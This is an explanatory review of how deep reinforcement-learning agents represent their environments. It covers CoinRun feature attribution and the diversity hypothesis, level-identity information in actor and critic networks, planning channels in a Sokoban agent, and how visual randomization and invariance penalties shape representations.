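An agent that performs as well on new levels as on its training levels no longer relies heavily on remembered levels, but it may have learned to look at almost anything the levels have in common. "Understanding RL Vision", which proposed the diversity hypothesis, investigated what a CoinRun agent looks at. It examined the third of five convolutional layers in a network trained on freshly generated levels for about two billion time steps, by which point the agent failed only about one level in 200.

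They began with attribution, which divides one of the network's outputs among the units that contributed to it. They chose the critic's estimate V, which in CoinRun is the discounted probability of reaching the coin. If a is the layer's activity for a given image and F is everything the network computes after that layer, then V = F(a), and the contributions are

a × ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα,

with the multiplication done unit by unit. In other words, one turns the whole layer up gradually from zero to its actual activity, records how sensitive the estimate is to each unit along the way, averages those sensitivities and multiplies by the unit's activity. The contributions add up to V − F(0). If the estimate is 0.9 and would be 0.5 with the layer silent, they sum to 0.4, perhaps +0.5 from units responding to a coin and −0.1 from units responding to a hazard.

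The layer has 32 channels, each a map of where on the screen some pattern appears, so a single image yields thousands of contributions. The researchers grouped these with non-negative matrix factorization. They collected the contributions from a few thousand images in a large table with one column per channel. Contributions can be negative, so they separated the positive and negative parts, then approximated the table by the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. One of these lists a few recurring combinations of channels, and the other gives the strength of each combination at each place in each image. The researchers then looked at the image patches where each combination was strongest.

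Most of the combinations were close to single channels, and many matched things a player would name: buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, the edges of boxes and the ends of platforms. They also helped explain mistakes. In one failed level, an enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the network, which has no memory, steered into it. In another level, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature.

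Calling such a feature a coin detector slightly overstates what it does. The screen is centered on the character and the coin is always to the right, so coins never appeared in the left half of the image and training never tested the feature there. The same channels also responded to a white square in the top left corner that shows the character's speed. A long wall also stands beside the coin at the end of every level. If the estimate ought to rise by 2% when the end comes into view, the network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with the same result. This ambiguity matters when the coin moves.

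The evidence so far concerns what the critic responds to. To test whether the features also affect play, the researchers erased one feature's direction at a time by editing the next layer's weights, then ran each edited agent on 10,000 levels. Erasing the buzzsaw feature raised the share of levels lost to buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses to enemies hardly changed. Erasing the feature for enemies moving left raised losses to those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. It also raised losses to enemies moving right from 0.12% to 0.97%, perhaps because enemies can turn around. In this report's terms, the actor uses these features as well as encoding them.

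Removing the feature did only about 40% as much damage as making buzzsaws completely invisible, which caused the original agent to lose 32.20% of levels to them. Further edits raised this to around 50% before they began to harm other abilities. The network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Even after two billion steps on varied levels, broad training had not merged everything about buzzsaws into one feature.

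### From 100 levels to 100,000

The same researchers trained an agent on only 100 levels and could interpret much less of its network. Its features focused on irrelevant background objects, which can indicate where the character is when the same 100 backgrounds repeat. The critic's estimate rose smoothly as the character advanced, which suggests that the network had memorized how many steps remained in each level.

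They trained two agents at each of seven training set sizes. Two researchers independently rated eight features of each agent, judging whether each feature focused consistently on the same objects and whether its effect on the estimate made sense. For each size, the table averages the two agents' completion rates and the four ratings.

| Training levels | Training levels completed | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Range of the four ratings |
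|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.97% | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 99.6% | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99.5% | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

Every agent completed more than 99% of its training levels, so differences in competence on familiar levels can't explain the trend. The average rating dips between 100 and 1,000 levels because of a single score. One researcher rated 52.5% of the features of one 100-level agent interpretable, while the other rated only 8.75% interpretable. Without the first researcher's ratings of that series of agents, the averages for the three smallest training sets rise from about 9% to 10% to 15%.

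The rise in ratings from 1,000 to 30,000 levels is much larger than the disagreements between raters, so it is probably real, but how much it proves is less certain. The raters didn't know the number of levels, but they could partly guess it, because the critic's estimate is smoother when the network has memorized a level's length. They also stopped rating when the trend seemed clear, which made them more likely to find one. The researchers call the results illustrative. The raters also marked a feature down if it relied on background objects. Such features are likely to fail on new levels, so the ratings partly measure generalization itself.

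The researchers did not repeat their edits on the agents trained on few levels, so the evidence that object features are used comes only from the broadly trained agent. The contrast with narrow training depends on attribution and human judgment. It would be useful to know whether a 100-level agent misses its jumps when blinded to its background objects.

These results led to the diversity hypothesis. It holds that a network will usually develop interpretable features at some level of abstraction if its training varies enough at that level, and only if it does. A level of abstraction is a scale of description, such as colors and edges, whole objects, or the rules of the game. CoinRun randomizes the arrangement of objects but draws them from a small set of pictures and always applies the same rules. If the hypothesis is right, an agent trained on CoinRun should have interpretable features for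 objects and few for anything simpler or more complex.

The "only if" half has better support. Interpretability fell sharply when the researchers removed variety in layout. Within the broadly trained network, the early layers seemed to consist mostly of memorized color patterns, the later layers mixed objects together in ways that were hard to interpret, and the clear features were in the middle, as predicted. Training on the same levels can also give more or less readable features depending on the architecture. The researchers found that using 5 convolutional layers instead of 12 gathered the object features into one layer, where they were easier to find.

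The "if" half of the hypothesis failed its most direct test. A standard way to picture what a unit responds to is to start from random noise and adjust the image until the unit is strongly active. For networks trained on photographs, this produces recognizable textures and parts of objects. For the CoinRun network, it produced featureless clouds of color. If the cause was a lack of visual variety, adding variety should have fixed it, so the researchers retrained the network with procedurally generated pictures of the objects and also tried adding noise to the images. Neither made a noticeable difference.

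Their explanation is that CoinRun requires very little vision, since a few small configurations of pixels are enough to tell a coin from a buzzsaw, even when the pictures vary. Diversity would then have to be judged against what the task requires. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because any failure could be blamed on too little variety or the wrong kind. Until someone can say in advance how much variety is enough, the "if" half of the hypothesis is more a rule of thumb than a theory. The researchers call the whole hypothesis highly unproven.

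*Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pvarelal, 2024) offers a different kind of evidence that agents learn meaningful features. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier studies of clusters in Atari agents could not separate meaning from appearance, because in a fixed game two moments that mean the same thing also look the same. In Procgen they can look quite different. The researchers grouped the internal states of Procgen agents and showed the matching video clips to 15 people, who mostly agreed that the groups made sense, with average ratings above 4 out of 5 for most questions. However, they had added a clustering module that shaped the features during training and fed its cluster labels back to the agent, so the tidy groups are partly a result of the module. They also did not compare agents trained on different numbers of levels.

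### Does the network still know which level it is in?

The 100-level agent's apparent step-counting showed up in the critic's estimate of future reward, and recognizing the level helps a critic make that estimate. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) explains why with the example of an assembly line where an agent accepts or rejects parts. The best action depends only on whether the current part is defective, but the expected future reward also depends on how many parts are left, which differs from level to level. An actor that identified the level could learn a rule such as "three objects means level 1, and in level 1 the triangle is bad," which fails on new levels.

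They measured this tendency as I(Z;L), the mutual information between the activity Z of the last representation layer, whether shared or separate, and the identity L of the level. It is zero if the activity has the same distribution in every level. With 200 equally common levels, its maximum is ln 200, or about 5.3 nats, reached when the activity always identifies the level. They estimated it in Procgen agents trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the actor-critic method used for most of the agents described above.

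A network shared by the actor and critic kept about 65% of the level-identity information available in the images. When the two had separate networks, the actor's kept about 52% and the critic's about 88%. The separated agents also scored better on both old and new levels, even against a shared network with four times as many parameters. Much of the level-specific information in a shared network therefore seems to serve the critic. The CoinRun researchers applied attribution to the critic's output of a shared network, so their results for the 100-level agent may exaggerate how much its actions depended on memorized levels.

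However, an agent can keep more level information and still generalize better. Garcin and colleagues also tested phasic policy gradient (PPG), which periodically trains the actor's network to predict value too, using much larger batches of experience. PPG's separate actor kept about 76% of the available level information, far more than PPO's, yet scored higher on new levels. When they varied the batch size, they found that the extra training updates accounted for most of the increase in level information, but performance improved only if the batches were large and diverse.

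Their explanation uses an identity from information theory. What a representation encodes about value, V, splits into two parts:

I(Z;V) = I(Z;V|L) + [ I(Z;L) − I(Z;L|V) ].

The first term is information about value that holds within any level, such as "a coin is close." The bracket is information tied to particular levels, such as "this is the short level with the blue background." Large and varied batches would add mostly to the first term. An agent can therefore encode a good deal of level-specific information without harm if its actions don't depend on it. Even an ideal actor's actions may reveal something about its level, because it rejects more parts in a level where many are defective.

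Garcin and colleagues argue that Bertran and colleagues' bound on the generalization gap still holds when I, the information a policy stores about its n training levels, is replaced with the actor's I(Z;L). But the stored information can keep growing as levels are added, whereas I(Z;L) measures only how well the network's current activity identifies the current level, so it can never exceed ln n. If the replacement were valid, the gap for agents trained on 16,000 mazes could be at most about 7 percentage points, yet Cobbe and colleagues measured almost 12. I(Z;L) is therefore better treated as a useful indicator of the generalization gap than as a guaranteed limit on it.

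The same idea appears in *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023), which proposes keeping this information low by choosing which levels the agent practices on. Some levels contribute more of it than others, and the amounts change during training, so adaptive sampling should be able to reduce it more than uniform sampling does.

Garcin and colleagues trained all their Procgen agents on 200 levels, so these results don't show how level information changes with breadth. Repeating the measurement on agents trained on 100 to 100,000 levels would show this, provided the comparison accounted for the maximum level information, ln n, which grows with the number of levels, n.

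Agents with equally narrow training can also generalize very differently. Moulin and Elbers (2025), in *Leveraging weights signals*, trained a second network to predict an agent's score on new levels from its weights alone. For agents that had each trained on a single small maze, the predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.94 using the raw weights and 0.89 using summary statistics of each layer, such as the variance. For 3,000 CoinRun agents, each trained briefly on 20 levels, the correlations were 0.42 using the raw weights and 0.57 using the summary statistics. The better CoinRun predictions explain about a third of the variation in scores. The weights evidently contain information about how well an agent generalizes, but we can't tell from a layer's variance whether the network detects coins or has memorized backgrounds.

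### Plans in a box-pushing agent

Some of the richest representations found so far come from agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a network with memory trained on 900,000 generated puzzles, each with four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid. A linear probe on the network's activity predicted, with over 90% accuracy and up to 50 steps ahead, which way a box would move from a given square.

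They then edited the activity to change the probe's output and checked whether the box moved in the new direction. It did in 49% of cases on average, or 83% when they counted an edit as successful if any of the three other directions worked without an obvious dead end. A probe for the player's own future moves was also fairly accurate, but editing along its direction redirected the player only 7% of the time on average. The network encodes both kinds of plan but depends far more on the box plan, at least in the form these probes extract.

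*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces the plan to 59 channels that mark the squares from which a box or the player will later move in a certain direction. Wiping the memory of all 59 at each step lowered the share of puzzles solved by 58%. Wiping a random 37 of them lowered it by 41%, while wiping 37 other channels lowered it by 11%. The weights between the channels extend a path square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and retract it when it meets an obstacle. Multiplying these weights by 1.4 enabled the network to solve a puzzle on a 40 × 40 grid. The researchers found similar channels and weights in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

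The network has learned much more than a store of memorized solutions, but this work doesn't show whether training on 900,000 puzzles is the reason. It compares architectures and random starting points, with no matching network trained on only a few hundred puzzles. The architecture is probably part of the reason, because it applies the same weights at every square and so doesn't have to learn separately how a box moves in each part of the grid. Training the same network on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 puzzles, and wiping the corresponding channels in each, would show how much of the planning depends on the variety of training puzzles.

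## Does randomizing colors and textures make an agent ignore them?

CoinRun's seeds change layout and colors together, so experiments on the number of levels can't isolate the effect of varied appearance. Visual randomization varies only appearance, in the hope that the network will learn to ignore it. In 2019, two groups examined the internal representations of agents trained this way, and their findings seem to disagree. Dai and colleagues found that randomized visuals made a network's representations of different-looking scenes overlap more. Slaoui, Clements and colleagues, in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, found that an agent trained on randomized backgrounds kept separate representations for different colors.

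### Forty agents, two robot arms

Dai and colleagues trained agents to move a simulated robot arm until its tip came within 10 cm of a red ball. They used two arms, the Fetch and the Jaco. In the Fetch task, the ball lay on a flat table and the agent moved the gripper directly. The Jaco task was harder because the ball could be anywhere in a three-dimensional space beside the robot and the agent had to set the speeds of six joints. Every agent saw a 64 × 64 pixel color image. Half of the agents also had joint sensing, which gave them the positions, angles and velocities of the arm's joints. The only reward was 1 for reaching the ball.

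Half of the agents trained with the simulator's plain visuals. For the other half, the simulator randomized the colors, textures and color gradients of the robot, table, floor and sky at the start of every episode and again at every time step. The ball stayed red, and the camera's viewpoint and the physics did not change. Two robot arms, each with or without joint sensing and with or without randomization, made eight conditions. The researchers trained five agents in each condition, using different random seeds.

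They then tested the agents on fixed grids of ball positions, with 20 time steps per attempt. The table gives success rates without randomized training, then with it.

| Test condition | Fetch, camera only | Fetch, with joint sensing | Jaco, camera only | Jaco, with joint sensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain visuals | 1.000 → 0.983 | 1.000 → 0.997 | 0.995 → 0.650 | 0.995 → 0.991 |
| Extra yellow ball | 0.993 → 0.970 | 0.875 → 0.995 | 0.281 → 0.640 | 0.451 → 0.987 |
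| Extra blue ball | 1.000 → 0.970 | 0.995 → 0.997 | 0.720 → 0.650 | 0.914 → 0.991 |
| Extra red cube | 0.775 → 0.913 | 0.243 → 0.963 | 0.274 → 0.636 | 0.258 → 0.970 |
| Dim light | 0.467 → 0.893 | 0.325 → 0.983 | 0.874 → 0.473 | 0.587 → 0.442 |
| Noisy image | 0.980 → 0.985 | 0.988 → 0.970 | 0.635 → 0.575 | 0.478 → 0.896 |
| Reflective surface | 0.447 → 0.972 | 0.570 → 0.985 | 0.734 → 0.429 | 0.618 → 0.946 |
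| Camera moved 20 cm | 0.008 → 0.093 | 0.000 → 0.153 | 0.394 → 0.141 | 0.399 → 0.356 |
| Invisible arm | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.000 → 0.023 | 0.000 → 0.007 | 0.001 → 0.916 |

Randomization helped the Fetch agents handle a reflective table, although no surface had been reflective in training. For agents without joint sensing, it raised success from 0.447 to 0.972. It helped very little when the camera was moved, and the same randomized agents had a success rate of 0.093. Random colors and textures evidently taught the agents to cope with some new surface appearances, but not with a new viewpoint. In dim light, randomization greatly helped the Fetch agents but made the Jaco agents worse.

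Jaco agents trained without randomization mostly failed when an extra red cube or yellow ball appeared, but a blue ball did less harm. Yellow contains red in a camera image, so Dai and colleagues conclude that these agents were mainly looking for a large red area. Random colors would sometimes have made part of the table or arm reddish too, so redness alone would have been a less reliable way to find the ball.

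A further test makes this benefit look less certain. The researchers took the best agent from each condition and tried the extra object in nine positions. With the red cube, the randomized agents succeeded 41% to 50% of the time. That was better than the matching agents without randomization, at 18% to 44%, but far below most of the rates in the table. Success varied little between the nine positions, so Dai and colleagues infer that the object's location hardly matters, but this doesn't explain why the average was so much lower.

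Surprisingly, the Jaco agent without joint sensing was almost perfect on randomized visuals but succeeded only 65% of the time on the simulator's plain ones, which ought to be an easy special case. Dai and colleagues say the agent may in some sense have overfitted to the randomized visuals. Agents whose visuals changed only between episodes showed the same gap, so constant flicker was not the cause. Adding joint sensing closed the gap, so the agent probably had trouble locating its own arm rather than the ball.

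Randomization also changed which information some agents relied on. A Jaco agent with joint sensing doesn't need to see its arm, but when the arm was made invisible, the success rate of the agent trained without randomization fell to almost zero. The agent trained with randomization still had a success rate of 0.916. Constantly changing the arm's appearance presumably made the joint readings more dependable than what the agent saw.

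### How much do the representations overlap?

To see whether the randomized networks had become more invariant, Dai and colleagues used a measure called the entanglement score, or soft nearest neighbor loss. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, developed the version they used. Let xᵢ be the representation of image i and yᵢ the group it belongs to. For a batch of B images, the score is

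−(1/B) Σᵢ ln [ Σ_{j≠i, yⱼ=yᵢ} exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/T) ].

The fraction in brackets is the chance that a randomly picked neighbor of an image belongs to the same group as the image, when nearby representations are much more likely to be picked than distant ones. If every group forms its own tight cluster, the chance is close to 1 and the score is close to 0. If seven equally large groups are completely mixed, the chance is about 1/7 and the score is about 1.95. The temperature T sets how quickly the chance of being picked falls with distance.

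In the robot experiments, the groups were the test conditions, such as plain visuals, dim light or an extra object. A high score therefore means the network represents these conditions similarly.

| Agent | First convolutional layer | Second convolutional layer | Fully connected layer | Memory layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, camera only, plain | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Fetch, camera only, randomized | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
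| Fetch, joint sensing, plain | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Fetch, joint sensing, randomized | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Jaco, camera only, plain | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Jaco, camera only, randomized | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Jaco, joint sensing, plain | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Jaco, joint sensing, randomized | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.21 | 1.37 |

Randomized training raised the score in every layer of every kind of agent, and scores mostly rose from early to late layers. In the memory layer of the Jaco agent with joint sensing, the typical chance of picking a neighbor from the same condition fell from about 52% to about 25%. Dai and colleagues take this as evidence that randomization makes networks largely invariant to irrelevant visual detail instead of teaching them a separate strategy for each kind of scene.

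That goes a little too far. The Jaco agent that struggled with plain visuals shows almost no gain in its last two layers, from 0.52 to 0.55 and from 0.68 to 0.73. The researchers don't report the spread between seeds, so differences that small may be noise. They also computed the scores after reducing the activity to two dimensions, which distorts distances, and they list a temperature of zero, which the formula does not allow. The scores are better for comparing agents than for judging how invariant any one of them is.

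Overlap can also be a fault. An agent ought to notice when the camera has moved, because the same spot in the image now corresponds to a different place in the room. If it represents both views alike, it will reach for the wrong place. In maps of the Jaco agents' activity, images from the moved camera typically overlapped with ordinary ones, and the randomized Jaco agent with joint sensing succeeded only 36% of the time with the camera moved. A network scores better for ignoring any difference between the groups, whether or not the difference matters.

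### Filters, saliency maps and memory

Dai and colleagues also searched for the image that most activates each filter in the convolutional layers. Without randomization, the filters responded to simple, colorful patterns. With randomization, more first-layer filters responded to high-contrast edges, and second-layer filters responded to something like the red ball surrounded by blue-green. The randomized agents' filters also had more regular spatial structure, and those in the second layer had larger weights. This fits the idea that randomization made the networks rely more on shape and contrast and less on plain color.

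A filter's preferred picture can be misleading. In one randomized Jaco agent, several filters looked dead because their preferred pictures were almost black, but removing one of them lowered success from 81% to 72%.

The researchers also removed the other filters one at a time. They found no sign that randomization made the networks more redundant, although they had expected it to make the loss of any one filter matter less. Removing a filter hardly affected the Fetch agents' performance, with or without randomization, while the effects on the Jaco agents varied widely. Removal sometimes improved the success of agents that were already performing poorly in unfamiliar conditions.

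The saliency maps fit the success rates in some cases and contradict them in others. The researchers made the maps by covering each patch of the image with the matching patch of an average image instead of blurring it, because agents sometimes mistook a blurred patch for the ball. Fetch agents trained without randomization were sensitive to the extra objects, while the randomized ones mostly were not. But the randomized Fetch agent with joint sensing was sensitive to the red cube, and its success rate fell only about 3 percentage points when the cube appeared. The one without joint sensing was not sensitive to the cube, but its rate fell 7 points. Among Jaco agents trained without randomization, one was very sensitive to the cube and another barely at all, yet both success rates fell more than 70 points.

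The maps and the test results also didn't match when the arm was made invisible. The randomized Fetch agent with joint sensing was the only Fetch agent that ignored its gripper, according to its map, but its success still fell to 0.023 without a visible arm. Dai and colleagues caution that an invisible arm is unusual enough that it could disrupt an agent for other reasons.

Internally, the networks differ most clearly in how they use memory. Each network had a recurrent layer, which carries information from one time step to the next. The researchers held this layer's state at its average value and measured how success on plain visuals changed.

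| Agent | Plain training: normal → constant memory | Randomized training: normal → constant memory |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch, camera only | 1.000 → 0.988 | 0.983 → 0.658 |
| Fetch, with joint sensing | 1.000 → 0.990 | 0.997 → 0.838 |
| Jaco, camera only | 0.995 → 0.919 | 0.650 → 0.422 |
| Jaco, with joint sensing | 0.995 → 0.943 | 0.991 → 0.746 |

Agents trained on plain visuals could do the task almost entirely from the current image, but randomized agents lost 16 to 33 percentage points when they had only that image. They plausibly needed memory because a single image with random colors is hard to read, and combining several gives a better estimate of where the ball and arm are. They weren't using memory to infer friction or weight, since physics never varied. Resetting the recurrent connections to their untrained values did little harm to nearly all agents, so for the randomized ones, having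 some running record of the past seems to have mattered more than training the connections that keep it.

### A pole on a cart, and a penalty for noticing colors

Slaoui and colleagues used a simpler task, Cartpole, in which the agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. They varied only the background color of the images the agent saw. They trained the agent with DQN (deep Q-network), which learns to estimate the return of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate.

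They compared three kinds of agent. The normal agent trained on a white background. The randomized agent got a new background color in each episode. The regularized agent acted only on the white background but had an additional training objective:

L(θ) = L_RL(θ) + λ · E_s E_φ ‖ f_θ(s) − f_θ(φ(s)) ‖²

θ is the network's weights, and L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss. The image s comes from the agent's own play, and φ(s) is the same image with a randomly chosen background color. The function f_θ gives the activity of the last hidden layer, so the second term is the squared distance between the representations of the two images, averaged over situations and colors. λ sets how strongly training penalizes that distance. If λ is zero, the agent trains as usual on a white background.

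The penalty compares the same situation in two colors. Under ordinary randomization, the agent sees each situation in one color at a time and has to learn from reward alone that the color makes no difference.

In their starkest test, the researchers used two separate ranges of background colors, one very dark and one very light. They recorded one episode of play on a white background, recolored the images and mapped the last hidden layer's activity with t-SNE, a method that flattens high-dimensional data and is designed to keep nearby points together. The randomized agent's map split into dark and light groups, while the colors overlapped in the regularized agent's map.

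Background color also affected the value the networks estimated for the same situation. For agents trained on half of all possible colors, the standard deviation of this estimate across colors was 10.1 for the normal agent, 6.2 for the randomized agent and 3.7 for the regularized one. The randomized agent's scores also varied considerably from color to color, while the regularized agent's were consistently high.

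Slaoui and colleagues give a theoretical reason to want this consistency. Let K be the largest change in an agent's action probabilities per unit of change in the image when only the visuals vary. If rewards are never larger than r_max in size, the expected returns η₁ and η₂ under two visual variants φ₁ and φ₂ satisfy

|η₁ − η₂| ≤ 2 r_max K ‖φ₁ − φ₂‖ / (1 − γ)²,

where ‖φ₁ − φ₂‖ is the largest difference between the two versions of any image. A smaller K therefore guarantees more similar returns. But with γ at 0.99, the denominator multiplies everything by 10,000, so the guarantee says little unless K is tiny. It supports the aim of the penalty more than it predicts how well the penalty works.

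A toy experiment shows why reward alone doesn't enforce consistency. In a grid of nine squares, an agent could reach the goal by two equally good paths around a fire. It also received an irrelevant number, either +5 or −5. Taking a different path for each number didn't reduce its reward, so ordinary training didn't discourage this. Randomized agents took the same path for both numbers 86% of the time, while regularized agents did so every time.

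The penalty also made learning easier. When trained on an eighth of the color range, the randomized Cartpole agent learned more slowly than the others, and on half of the range its final performance was also worse. When agents trained on a car-racing game with the whole color range and PPO, the algorithm Dai and colleagues used, the randomized agent failed to learn, while the regularized agents drove well on many backgrounds. However, the penalty did not make agents ignore color in general, since both the randomized and the regularized Cartpole agents did poorly on grays darker than any they had trained with.

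### Why might the two studies disagree?

The two groups disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Dai and colleagues compared randomized agents with agents trained on plain visuals, while Slaoui and colleagues mostly compared randomized agents with regularized ones. When Slaoui and colleagues included a normal agent, the randomized agent was less sensitive to color (6.2 versus 10.1). Both sets of results are consistent with random visuals making a network less sensitive to appearance, but not invariant to it.

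Several factors could explain the remaining difference between heavy overlap in one case and clear separation in the other. These explanations are hypotheses, because nobody has varied the factors one at a time while measuring the representations.

The results may differ because of how they were measured. Dai and colleagues scored overlap only between new test conditions, so their agents might also have separated the random colors used in training. The maps by Slaoui and colleagues could exaggerate a small effect. When an agent balances a pole well, successive situations are nearly identical, so even a slight influence of background color could outweigh the differences between situations and split the map in two. The ball positions in the robot task vary much more. A fairer measure would divide the distance between two colorings of one situation by the distance between different situations.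 *The Right Future for Action* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar ratio for a robot model to compare original scenes with re-textured and re-lit copies, though not to test the effect of randomized training.

The algorithm could also matter. DQN trains its action-value estimates partly on its own estimates for the next situation, so errors that depend on color can feed back into training. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that strong image alterations can make these estimates highly variable. The car-racing experiment doesn't show whether the algorithm matters, because the randomized PPO agent never learned the task. The two groups' networks also differed, since only the robot agents had recurrent memory.

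The difference may also come from how often the visuals changed. In Cartpole, the background kept its color for a whole episode, so a network could in principle treat each color as a separate game. In the robot task, colors changed at every step, which makes this much harder. Dai and colleagues also trained agents with one set of visuals per episode. They reported that these agents had the same performance gap, but did not report how much their representations overlapped.

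Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide indirect support in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*. They trained a model on simulated demonstrations to turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, then tested it on real robots. Changing the background at every frame instead of once per episode raised the real-world success rate in all five tasks, by 5.6 percentage points on average. The largest gain, from 10.2% to 23.1%, was in placing a cup on a coaster. Doing the same with lighting added less than 1 point on average. The researchers suggest that the faster changes made the model attend to the relevant objects, but they measured success rather than representations, and the model learned by imitation.

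Gaps in the color range are a plausible but incomplete explanation for the dark and light groups. If a network never sees intermediate colors, nothing in training links its response to dark backgrounds with its response to light ones. However, Slaoui and colleagues found the same kind of separation between pink and green in agents trained on half of the color range, which had no deliberate gap.

The randomized Cartpole agents may also have needed more training. All three kinds of agent trained for the same number of steps, but the randomized ones learned more slowly, so their maps might reflect incomplete learning. Newer work on robots that learn from demonstrations makes this plausible. In *Attention from Action, for Action* (2026), randomizing tabletop backgrounds had mixed effects with 100 demonstrations per task but helped in all three tasks tested with 1,000. But more data may not always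 be enough. In *Real2Render2Real* (2025), a wider variety of backgrounds and table textures lowered one robot policy's success rate from 53.3% to 33.3%, even with 1,000 demonstrations.

Neither 2019 study shows how the agents' networks used color information. A DQN agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, so a color that raised all the estimates equally would change the network's activity but not the agent's behavior. The randomized agent's uneven scores suggest that color affected at least some of its actions. Activation patching between pink and green backgrounds could test whether the separation in the last hidden layer caused this effect.

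### Invariance by design

Researchers still use explicit penalties like the one from 2019, and newer versions address its main weakness, which is that a network could reduce the penalty to zero by giving every image the same representation. In Slaoui and colleagues' method, only the need to earn reward prevents this. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the squared-distance penalty but applies it only to one part of the representation, called content. Another part, called style, can change with appearance.

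Wang and colleagues add two more objectives. First, the network must reconstruct its full representation of the original image from the content of the altered image and the style of the original, which fails if the content still carries the altered appearance. Second, it must predict the next content from the current content and the agent's action. This prediction objective is meant to favor information that matters for control, because content can include details irrelevant to the task, such as the robot's shadow in Wang and colleagues' example. But a shadow that moves with the robot is also easy to predict, so the objective may not always remove it.

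*VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that plan with a learned model of what will happen next. A visual change can do more harm in these agents because an error in the first representation carries over into every predicted step. During training, every image is shifted slightly, and half of each batch is also blended with unrelated pictures. The network has to predict the same future from the blended and unblended images, and a separate penalty keeps the two representations of a single image close together.

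When Park and colleagues applied the strong alteration to all images instead of half, performance on simulated control tasks was only 48% of the full method's. As in the Cartpole result, the benefit of more visual variety depended on how carefully the agent was trained on it. On simulated robot manipulation with new visual distractions, the full method averaged 131.8 points, compared with 40.2 for the same planning agent without the additions.

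### Which part of the appearance varied?

Appearance can vary in many ways, and training on one kind of variation may not help with another. Srivastava, Sathish and Rao tested this in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026), using agents that had to find an object, such as a bed, in a simulated house. They trained each agent in one house, then changed one aspect of the house's appearance at a time while keeping the floor plan, the objects' positions and the starting points the same.

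New materials on the walls, floors and ceilings reduced success the most, from an average of 0.94 to 0.66 across eight kinds of agent. New lighting reduced it only to 0.92. For the ordinary PPO agent, replacing the goal object with another of the same type was as harmful as changing those materials, with success falling from 0.94 to 0.58. Yet the replacement shifted the image's overall colors by only about one gray level out of 255, while new lighting shifted them by about five and left the agent's success at 0.95. How much an image changes is therefore a poor guide to what an agent depends on.

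Srivastava and colleagues also trained PPO agents on images with random changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. When only the goal object changed, these agents scored 0.78, compared with 0.58 for ordinary PPO. When materials, lighting and sky changed together, both kinds scored 0.52. Adding new objects lowered the scores to 0.35 and 0.29, a difference too small to be reliable. The color changes gave a clearer advantage halfway through training, but it shrank as both kinds of agent trained further. Random hue and brightness changes affect the whole image, whereas new wallpaper changes one surface and may add a pattern. A network can therefore learn to tolerate the random color changes and still depend on how particular surfaces look.

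The match between training and test also matters for a walking humanoid robot. In *VLK* (2026), the test scenes had varied lighting and camera positions. The robot succeeded in 41% of simulated trials when trained without visual randomization, 48% when training varied only the camera, 87% when it varied only the lighting, and 90% when it varied both. For their robot arms, by contrast, Jin and colleagues found that varying the camera position or the table height usually helped more than varying backgrounds or lighting, and that varying everything worked best.

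The most robust agent in Srivastava and colleagues' houses planned with features from DINOv2, an image network that had already been trained on a large collection of pictures and stayed fixed while the agent trained. The agent's invariance did not come from randomized training. It still found the object 83% of the time under all the visual changes combined, but repainting the surfaces alone lowered its success rate from 99% to 89%.

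## When does an agent learn to represent what varies instead of ignoring it?

The color of a wall never changes the best route through a house, so an agent loses nothing by ignoring it. Friction does change the best action, since a stride that is safe on a rough floor can cause a fall on a slippery one. An agent that did not represent friction would have to walk the same way on both floors.

### Two floors that look the same

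Suppose a robot takes 100 strides per episode. The floor is rough in half the episodes and slippery in the other half, and the two look identical. A short stride earns 0.6 points on either floor. A long stride earns 1 point on the rough floor and nothing on the slippery one.

A robot without memory has to follow one rule on both floors. Long strides average 0.5 points and short ones 0.6, so it does best by taking short strides everywhere, which earns 60 points per episode. A robot with memory can try one long stride and remember the result. It then earns 100 points on the rough floor and 59.4 on the slippery one, for an average of 79.7. A robot that knew the floor in advance would average 80. The robot with memory loses 0.6 points by testing a slippery floor, however long the episode lasts. The robot without memory loses 40 points in every rough episode, and would lose 400 if episodes lasted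 1,000 strides.

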